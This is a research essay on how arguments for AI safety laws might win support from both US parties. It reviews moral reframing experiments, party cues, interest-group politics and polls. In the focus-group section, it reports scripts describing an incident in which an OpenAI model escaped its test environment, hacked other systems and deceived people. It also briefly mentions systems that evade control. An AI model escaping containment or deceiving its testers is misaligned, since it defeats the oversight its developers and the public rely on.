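| Same-sex marriage (261) | Fairness: the law should treat citizens equally | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Conservatives: +0.58 |
| English as the official language (278) | None; the comparison was a neutral text | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Liberals: +0.42 |

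The marriage experiment also had a control group that read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty argument were 0.52 points more supportive than that group, so the loyalty argument's advantage over the fairness argument came from persuading them, not from the fairness argument lowering support.

However, the "conservatives" in these results were only mildly conservative. The samples leaned liberal, and the researchers calculated the effects for someone one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average. In the health and marriage experiments, that person would score about 4.7 or 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is moderate. Most Republican senators are probably well to the right of that.

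Later evidence is stronger. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) reports two experiments with 4,138 people in total. The second was nationally representative and preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results. Participants read about Scott Miller, an invented Democratic presidential candidate who wanted a higher minimum wage and more public spending. Miller defended these policies by appealing to economic justice and compassion in one version, and to patriotism, family and respect for tradition in another.

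On a 100-point scale, conservatives supported the patriotic Miller 13 points more than the egalitarian one in the first experiment and 10 points more in the second. Among moderates, the differences were 5 and 4 points. Liberals as a whole showed no clear preference, though the most liberal participants seemed to prefer the egalitarian version. Giving Miller more moderate policies won no extra support in either experiment.

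That last result suggests that sponsors of an AI bill could keep a demanding clause and change the reason they give for it. But participants in the experiments didn't hear replies from Miller's opponents, which Voelkel and colleagues say could weaken the effect. Some participants read a version about growth and employment, but the published analysis concentrates on the two moral versions, so it doesn't settle whether patriotic arguments persuade conservatives better than economic ones.

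### Guessing people's values, and failing to repeat the results

Step 2 is harder than it looks, because an advocate who knows only that someone is conservative knows rather little about that person's morals. In the 2015 experiment on official English, political ideology explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in how highly people ranked fairness among the five values, and about 28 per cent of the variation on another measure of fairness.

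Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about assigning values by party. In three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Matching the message to each person's own top value only modestly increased climate concern and related attitudes. An AI safety advocate speaking to conservatives therefore needn't avoid talking about harm to people, and purity and loyalty may be worse places to start than the theory implies.

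Asking people directly is one way around the problem. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) tested this in a preregistered field experiment on abortion, in which canvassers matched their arguments to each person's values. The approach persuaded people. It is closer to real campaigning than an online text is, but it requires a conversation with each person. That would be expensive for a national campaign, though practical for a lobbyist trying to persuade forty members of Congress.

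Several attempts to repeat the environmental results have fully or partly failed. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* used separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, each pretested with 96 American adults to confirm that it conveyed the intended value. The preregistered replication found no effect on environmental intentions, according to a thesis by Chen (2026). Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to reproduce *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an influential 2016 paper by Wolsko and colleagues. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values did not bring conservatives' environmental attitudes or intentions closer to those of liberals. A Turkish experiment with 699 people, *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025),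 reproduced only some of the 2013 findings.

These failures make reframing look much less dependable than it did in 2015, though they concern the environment and the candidate experiments still stand. Perhaps Americans have heard so much about climate change from their own party that a new message can no longer persuade them. If so, reframing might still work on AI while the parties' positions remain unsettled. Advocates would have to use it early, because it would become less effective as the parties divided, which is when they would need it most.

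### Whether moral appeals change behaviour

The case for moral duty depends on people making some personal sacrifice, which is harder than agreeing with a message. In *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals*, Xu, Mulder and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies that measured behaviour, which had given mixed results. According to a summary from their university, the University of Groningen, moral appeals do change behaviour, especially when they also mention social norms and use negative framing.

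Another 2026 meta-analysis found that moral reminders had a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with significant backfiring in 12 per cent of studies. Reminders about an action's consequences were particularly effective, while reminders about what other people approve of were more likely to backfire. For AI safety advocates, this favours explaining who could get hurt over telling people which views others approve of.

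Xu suspects that the setting matters too. In a polarised field such as climate policy, a moral appeal may make people feel that their group is under attack, while in a less polarised one such as paying taxes, it may simply remind them of a norm. Xu has not yet tested this, but it fits the climate replications. If Xu is right, a moral campaign for AI laws could weaken its own effect by making the issue more partisan.

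### Using values one does not hold

Few people reframe their arguments without prompting. In a 2015 study by Feinberg and Willer, participants could win entry to a $50 prize draw by writing an argument that would persuade the other side. Only 9 per cent of liberals writing in favour of same-sex marriage appealed to conservative values, and 34 per cent contradicted those values. Among conservatives writing in favour of official English, 8 per cent appealed to liberal values.

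People were better at recognising a reframed argument than at writing one. When the researchers showed other participants two finished arguments, 64 per cent of liberals and 85 per cent of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side. Of those who did, 20 per cent of the liberals and 6 per cent of the conservatives said they still wouldn't use it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals about this reluctance. Those willing to use the technique thought it would work, while those who objected were worried about their integrity.

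Tailoring a moral argument to its audience is sometimes dishonest. An atheist who tells a congregation that God forbids superintelligence is lying about their own beliefs. They could honestly say, "I don't share your faith, but your own teaching gives you a reason to care about this," and the listeners could judge the argument for themselves. A useful test of honesty is whether the speaker could explain the method to the audience without ruining its effect.

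Advocates can be honest about their beliefs and still make a harmful argument. The purity argument for health care described uninsured Americans as unclean and diseased, which could increase contempt for the people the policy was supposed to help. An AI campaign that stirred up disgust at people who use chatbots for company would have the same fault. Voelkel and colleagues point out that oppressive regimes have also tied redistribution to loyalty and purity, and conclude that whether reframing is ethical depends on its ends. That standard seems too lenient, because a good law would not excuse deceiving the people whose support it needed.

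Advocates can avoid much of the problem by letting people argue from values they really hold. A pastor can talk about the soul, for example, and a union leader about dignity at work. But the original advocates then lose some control over what the coalition asks for. The pastor may care most about chatbots that imitate friendship and the union leader about layoffs, which could leave nobody defending the clause on testing frontier models.

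## The case that parties and interest groups matter more than wording

Advocates of AI safety laws, whether they appeal to jobs or to duty, assume that the choice of argument has a large effect on who supports a law. Sceptics doubt this because they think opponents can usually cancel the gains from a good message, and most voters take their positions from party leaders anyway. They also think organised interests largely decide which bills get a vote. If the sceptics are right, an advocate would do better to spend a month recruiting one Republican committee chair than testing slogans.

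### What happens when opponents reply

In a typical framing experiment, people read one version of a message and give their opinion straight away. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political topics. On average, framing had a medium-sized effect on attitudes and emotions, but the effect was small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed. Framing had a negligible effect on behaviour. That may be the more discouraging result for advocates, because senators notice phone calls, donations and votes more than a slight improvement in opinion.

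Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on competing frames. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked people about a plan to limit urban growth. They had used pretests to identify strong arguments (the plan would preserve open space, or would cost too much) and weak ones (it would build community, or voters lacked the knowledge to decide). A strong argument on its own moved opinion. When people read strong arguments from both sides, their average opinion was close to that of people who had read neither. Repeating a weak argument made it little more persuasive, and a weak reply to a strong argument sometimes pushed people further towards the strong one.

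The timing of the reply matters too. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented competing messages weeks apart. Most people sided with the message they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought hard about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

Suppose half of all voters support a law requiring tests of frontier AI. Also suppose that hearing the supporters' message raises support by 8 percentage points, hearing the opponents' message lowers it by 7, and the two effects add together.

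| Who hears what | Change in support among all voters |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone hears only the supporters | +8.0 points |
| Everyone hears both sides | +1.0 |
| 30% hear the supporters and 60% hear the opponents | −1.8 |
| The same, but better wording makes the supporters' message worth 10 points | −1.2 |
| The original wording, but 60% hear each side | +0.6 |

The top row shows what a one-sided experiment measures, and there the message looks like a great success. In the third row, the same message belongs to a losing campaign. Improving it by a quarter, which would be a remarkable result for copywriters, recovers only 0.6 points, while reaching twice as many people recovers 2.4. These invented figures illustrate why a sceptic would ask how much money each side has before asking what its advertisements are about.

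The example may be too pessimistic, because few people have a settled view of model testing and opponents don't respond to every argument. An advocate who speaks to a legislator in private, or to a congregation that hears no one else on the subject, is in a situation closer to the top row than to the third.

### How party cues compete with arguments

A party cue is a signal from party leaders about which side of an issue their supporters should take. Following such cues can be sensible. Few voters have time to read a bill on AI testing, and someone who has agreed with a party on ten other issues might reasonably guess that it is right about this one.

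Cues can also override a policy's content. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. Once they learned which party backed the programme, they followed their party almost regardless of its content, and most denied that the label had influenced them. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), used the fact that Donald Trump had at times backed both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Many Republicans moved towards the liberal position when they learned that Trump had supported it. A Republican president could therefore bring many voters round to an AI safety law without any change in the arguments for it, but Trump's remarks about winning the AI race already work as a cue against one.

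*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013), the study that sceptics rely on most, directly compares party cues with arguments. Its experiments covered a proposal to allow more offshore drilling for oil and gas, and the DREAM Act, which would have given some immigrants who arrived illegally as children a path to legal status.

Except for a control group, participants read one argument for the proposal and one against, each rated strong or weak in pretests. Some read nothing about the parties. Others read that Republicans in Congress tended to take one side and Democrats the other, but that the parties were not far apart and had members on both sides. The rest read that the parties tended to take these same sides but were far apart and internally united, so any difference in results between these last two groups came from how divided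 the parties seemed.

| What participants read about the parties | A strong argument met a weak one | The arguments were equally strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Opinion moved towards the strong argument | The arguments largely cancelled out |
| The parties disagreed but overlapped | Opinion moved towards the strong argument, even against the participant's own party | Participants followed their party |
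| The parties were far apart and united | Participants followed their party, even when it had the weak argument | Participants followed their party |

When the parties seemed far apart, participants also rated their own side's argument as more effective, even if pretests had shown it to be weak. They were more confident in the resulting opinions, although they had paid less attention to the substance.

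This only partly supports the sceptics, because arguments did outweigh party cues as long as each party seemed to have members on both sides. A bill with a few Republican sponsors might therefore be judged on its merits until the party's leaders united against it.

Later evidence suggests that party cues weaken arguments less than the 2013 results imply. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 issues with 4,531 Americans. Some participants also learned that the leader of their own party, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position shifted their views, often by more than the message did, but the message still persuaded them about as much as it persuaded participants who were not told the leader's position.

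Party loyalty did not stop people from responding to arguments. If a message raises support by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 6, support still falls by 2 points, but it would have fallen by 6 without the message. This study covered many more issues than the 2013 experiments, so it is probably the better guide to a typical issue. It still supports the sceptics on the size of the effects.

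Some kinds of support from both parties can also weaken the influence of party loyalty. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook tested opinions about an energy law. People relied less on their party when support for the law cut across party lines, but not when both parties backed it by consensus. One possible reason is that people have no clear party position to follow when their party is split. An AI bill backed by four to a dozen Republican senators would create this kind of split.

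### Why good messages are hard to find

Even advocates who want the best available wording don't seem to know what it is until they test it. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals' experience gave them no meaningful advantage. An advocate who is sure that arguments about jobs will persuade people better than arguments about duty, or the reverse, is making the kind of prediction that these professionals often got wrong.

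General theories of persuasion don't help much either. Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They had the testing platform's complete archive, so the results don't depend on which experiments someone chose to publish. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, by small but meaningful amounts. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive had limited power to predict which would do better, and that power varied with the context.

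Testing therefore mainly helps groups that can pay for it. Suppose a group has written five advertisements that raise support for a law by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between them. Picking one at random would gain 2 points on average, and always picking the best would gain about 3.2. Real tests are noisy, so a group that shows each advertisement to 2,500 people and picks the winner can expect about 2.8 points. If it can afford only 250 people for each, it can expect about 2.4, only 0.4 more than picking at random. Even the larger test's gain of 0.8 points matters only to a campaign that can show the winning advertisement to millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues likewise conclude from their own findings that experiments can increase the influence of money in elections.

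Even a well-chosen message may not change votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. General elections are a harder test than AI advocates face, because voters see each candidate's party on the ballot. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose.

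### Organised interests, and Baptists and bootleggers

Public opinion may not decide which laws pass. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, sets out the sceptics' argument that regression analyses find no relationship between what the public wants and what governments do, partly because the public gets its opinions from political leaders.

The best-known analysis of this kind, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), covered 1,779 proposed policy changes. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on whether a change happened. Critics point out that affluent and average Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted, and the analysis could not easily separate the two groups' influence.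 That objection applies less to the paper's estimate of interest groups' influence.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most of them, policy had not changed after four years. That favours AI companies that oppose regulation, because they win whenever policy stays the same. Supporters of a testing law need some organised group that gains from passing it.

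The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how interest groups combine with moral campaigners. The name comes from laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors one day a week. The two groups did not have to meet, and politicians could accept the bootleggers' help while giving the Baptists' reasons in public.

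The moral campaigners make the law respectable and complain if officials stop enforcing it. The firms pay for lobbying and care about the details of the text, which most moral campaigners do not read. Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when both groups support it. A standard example is the American clean-air law of 1977, which led regulators to require smoke-cleaning equipment on new coal plants even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to remove the main reason for buying cleaner coal from the west, which the rule helped them do.

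Several groups could play the bootlegger for an AI safety law, supporting it because they would profit. Testing firms would sell more tests, and security companies would sell protection for model weights. Large developers might also gain if compliance has a fixed cost. A duty that costs $30 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $30 billion, but 30 per cent from one with sales of $100 million. The computing threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill reduces this advantage, since it exempts companies that train only smaller models. A large developer seeking protection from small rivals would want a lower threshold, and a safety campaigner might want the same change for different reasons.

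Opponents of AI regulation use Yandle's idea as an accusation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cast people who fear AI catastrophe as the Baptists, and chief executives who want government protection from competition as the bootleggers. The charge is easy to make because almost any law benefits some firm, and it doesn't show that the law is bad. Eastern coal producers' motives, for example, had no bearing on whether sulphur dioxide harms people's lungs. But the charge gives campaigners a reason to check who asked for each clause.

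Yandle's account also predicts that some proposals will struggle however well advocates argue for them. Few firms would profit from a pause on advanced AI except developers that want time to catch up. More firms would profit from a testing requirement, so on this account it should be much easier to pass.

### Agreeing on a clause for different reasons

If people can back one text for such different reasons, advocates may not need a single winning frame. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that a particular protester should go free. They settle the case on narrow grounds without resolving their disagreement about theory. Legislators do the same. One might vote to protect an endangered bird because God made it and another because farmers need it to eat insects, and the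 statute does not have to mention either reason.

Sunstein saw several advantages in narrow agreements. People with deep disagreements can act together, and those who lose a vote lose only that decision, without an official ruling that their whole view of life is mistaken. Such agreements are also easier to revise as circumstances change.

Sunstein distinguished these agreements from ones in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. The Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act rests on such a principle, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal agreed on specific clauses for partly different reasons. Advocates who want a law with specific duties should therefore seek agreement on individual clauses, even if that makes their speeches less inspiring.

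Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which is about researchers and policy experts rather than political parties. Some of these people worked on present harms such as biased algorithms and others on the long-term risks of much more capable systems, and each camp often saw the other as a distraction. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps set aside the dispute over which problem matters more and cooperate on policies that both had reason to want.

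Groups with different concerns could all support requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. A union could support it to learn about harm to workers, a defence hawk to learn about stolen models, and someone who fears human extinction to get early warning of systems that evade control. Each could truthfully explain the requirement to their own supporters.

The agreement runs into problems when someone has to interpret it. Suppose a model deceives its testers but causes no damage. The person who fears extinction thinks the clause was written for such cases, while the union may see nothing to report. A text that does not state its purpose gives officials little help in deciding, and the three allies may find that they never agreed on what an "incident" was. Stix and Maas accept that these agreements can be brittle and do not want them to shut down debate about the underlying questions.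 Drafters can reduce the problem by listing the incidents that count, but a longer list gives the allies more to disagree about before the vote.

### Wording before the parties take sides

People who think frames matter can accept most of this evidence and still object that it is about established issues. On a new issue, party leaders may not have taken sides yet, so the public has no cue from them to outweigh the argument. Early wording might then influence which positions those leaders take.

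For example, an advocate might present a bill as a way to protect children or military secrets, and a Republican might agree to sponsor it. Journalists would then describe the bill as bipartisan, and Republican leaders who had no firm view would find it harder to oppose because one of their own members was sponsoring it. If the advocate instead presented the same bill as a check on corporate greed, the first sponsors might all be Democrats, and Republican leaders might oppose it simply because Democrats supported it. The wording would persuade hardly any voters in either case, but it would change which cue they later received.

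Some evidence suggests that AI was still at this stage in 2026. In the commentary *AIPolitics 19*, the political scientist Saunders argued that AI divides donors, staff and policy experts within each party. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, and Bernie Sanders were on the same side in the 2024 election but are far apart on AI. Most voters, by contrast, ranked AI well below inflation, immigration and health care, and had not sorted into camps for and against it. Their views still differed by party. Saunders cites figures from spring 2026 in which about 20 per cent of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56 per cent unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly at 33 per cent each.

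Voters in Festus, Missouri, also acted on AI without waiting for national leaders when they voted out half the city council over a data centre. Saunders thinks Republicans' disputes about AI are mostly over interests, such as who pays for electricity, which leaves room for a deal. Many Democrats, Saunders thinks, feel that AI threatens the worth of their degrees and their place in the world, which is harder to bargain over. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, as Saunders admits. Younger Democrats are slightly more favourable to AI than older ones, even though their degrees are arguably the most exposed.

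Sceptics can answer that leaders choose sides on a new issue to suit the donors and voters they already have, not on the basis of wording. Saunders expects AI to sort into party politics as trade and immigration did, by activating old divisions instead of creating new ones. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) indirectly supports this, finding that partisans have polarised across whole policy domains and not issue by issue. If so, voters who come to see AI safety as one more case of government regulating business will already know what their party thinks.

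That finding may leave some room for wording, because AI could fit into more than one domain. A testing law can look like business regulation, on which the parties have long disagreed, or like the control of dangerous weapons, on which they have sometimes cooperated. Which of these people have in mind is a question of framing. But experiments can't easily test whether early wording changes which domain an issue ends up in, because each issue goes through the process only once. There is also little time for wording to make a difference, since AI bills have already started to divide some state legislatures by party.

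Events could also settle the question before advocates do. Saunders borrows political economist Andy Hall's idea that a mass backlash would follow if unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people clearly blamed AI. In a real recession, politicians would also blame interest rates and tariffs, so they would still have to argue about the cause.

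## How voters respond to different arguments about AI risk

Republican and Democratic voters are now almost equally likely to worry about AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell the Pew Research Center that AI's growing presence in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By 2025 the gap had closed, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats giving that answer, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

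Worrying about AI is different from wanting a law, and polls on AI laws conflict over which party supports them more. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults who were briefed on several proposals and shown arguments on both sides before giving their views. Slightly more Republicans than Democrats wanted a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people's health care, jobs or housing. A Vanderbilt University poll also found Republicans slightly more supportive of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

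But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Democrats were far more likely to think the government had done too little. The center's summer follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found much the same.

| Pollster and date | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Require a government test before use | 84% | 81% |
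| Vanderbilt, via Axios, February 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 58% | 80% |
| Pew, via Tech Brew, 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |

### Why the party gap changes from poll to poll

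The Vanderbilt gap could be chance, since a sample of 1,032 people can easily produce a five-point difference between parties. The Annenberg gap is too large for that and most likely comes from what the question asked. Saying that the government has done too little means criticising the Trump administration, which Democrats are more willing to do than Republicans. Distrust of the administration could also have lowered Democrats' support in the Maryland poll, which described a test that the government itself would run.

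None of these pollsters tested that explanation, but it fits the figures on trust. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. If the explanation is right, both parties' answers will shift when the other party wins the presidency, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

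The parties also differ over who should regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do it. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet 75 per cent of Republicans in the Maryland survey wanted a treaty banning weapons that fire autonomously, with a UN agency to enforce it. Perhaps Republicans dislike international coordination in general but will accept a particular treaty once they have heard the case for it.

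Most voters also seem willing to risk falling behind China. When respondents in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) had to choose, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to oppose regulation, but more Republicans favoured it than opposed it.

Democrats and Republicans differ less over AI's effects on children's safety and privacy than over its effects on jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. For children's safety online, the figures were 66 and 57 per cent, and for privacy they were 74 and 65 per cent. An advocate seeking a concern shared by both parties would therefore do better with children or privacy than with jobs.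 Local economic complaints are growing, though. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. Party politics may matter less elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI across the seven countries it covered.

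### Polls by advocacy groups

Advocacy groups choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, so their headline figures deserve less weight. Their polls are more useful for comparing how the same people answer different questions.

In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 66 per cent preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI. But when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban. A pollster who leaves out safety standards as an option can therefore find majority support for a ban.

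Party gaps in this survey were small. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of each party's voters wanted mandatory safety tests before release. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that overall support for oversight was lowest, at 59 per cent, for national-security testing of the most capable models. Security arguments may therefore be less persuasive than others, but the evidence is weak because the institute's questions described different policies as well as different reasons.

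The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, asked voters whether they agreed with quotations from public figures, without naming the speakers. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 60 per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI developers must "cultivate moral discernment". Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" drew agreement from 44 per cent, and 35 per cent agreed with a call by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to cut red tape so that American companies win.

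These results don't show that moral arguments win more support in general, because Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation" came last, with 32 per cent. Voters seem to have responded more to what each speaker wanted than to moral language. The Pope's statement was also easier to agree with than Hawley's because it was much milder.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment,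 they then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

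Advocates who warn of extinction therefore probably aren't undercutting allies who work on bias or jobs. It is less clear whether their warnings win votes for a law, because these results concern beliefs about AI, and the article does not compare Republicans with Democrats.

In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, a similar article on its benefits, or, in the control group, only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas by 0.80 points and increased the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not significantly reduce support for regulation. Companies' promises of cures and better schools may therefore improve people's opinion of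 AI without reducing their support for regulating it.

Each article combined several topics, so nobody can tell which argument produced the effect. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so the people who remained in the other groups may have been more attentive on average.

Messages about AI's energy use also seem to change people's beliefs about AI much more easily than their views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested such messages on 2,142 Americans, using scales from −100 to 100. Negative messages lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

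### Jobs, children, weapons or extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by campaigners who want the public to demand stronger AI laws, comes closest to testing the main arguments against each other. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

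Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children, while messages about extinction did worst. Messages about weapons did moderately well overall but appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

This ranking had no control group, so it can't show that any message persuades people. One of the 18 messages would have come first even if all of them had put people off. The messages differed in the harm they named, so an advocate who chooses to talk about job loss still doesn't know whether to stress lost wages or lost dignity. Although jobs ranked first, people in focus groups rarely connected their strong concern about their jobs to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

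Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

A simpler explanation is that many people find the danger hard to believe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and tracked their reactions. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception.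 Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious recommends starting with present harms, then describing the incident, and discussing catastrophe last. Conservatives accepted specific rules, such as incident reports or government testing, more readily than "more regulation". Participants in the July groups supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants only these rules may not need to mention catastrophe.

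Focus groups can't show how many voters would react in these ways. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result.

Disagreements among experts also suggest that the main obstacle is doubt that the danger is real. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered more in disputes about AI and human relationships. If voters resemble these guests, moral reframing should work better in arguments about chatbots that befriend children than in arguments about extinction, because doubtful voters first need a reason to think extinction is a real danger.

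### A Harvard audience before and after

At least one audience became more worried about extinction after hearing the argument that AI could cause it. On 11 March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a short talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes.

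*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and 61 per cent chose the same one both times. The mean rose by only about 6 points.

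Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on the risk of human extinction from AI, so we can infer little from their responses about how ordinary voters would respond. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in a 2023 national poll. Even the attendees who were new to the subject were probably more curious about it than most people who know little about AI.

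Self-selection limits the comparison, which also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees and has no control group. People may also have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The survey did not ask about party affiliation or support for any law.

### The comparison nobody has run

Nobody has published an experiment that tests how economic, security and moral arguments about the same AI danger affect Republicans' and Democrats' support for the same safety bill. Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments on surveillance and hiring come closest, but they didn't include security arguments. Researchers also haven't tested how these three arguments for an AI safety law compare after an opponent replies, Trump takes a position, or a month passes.

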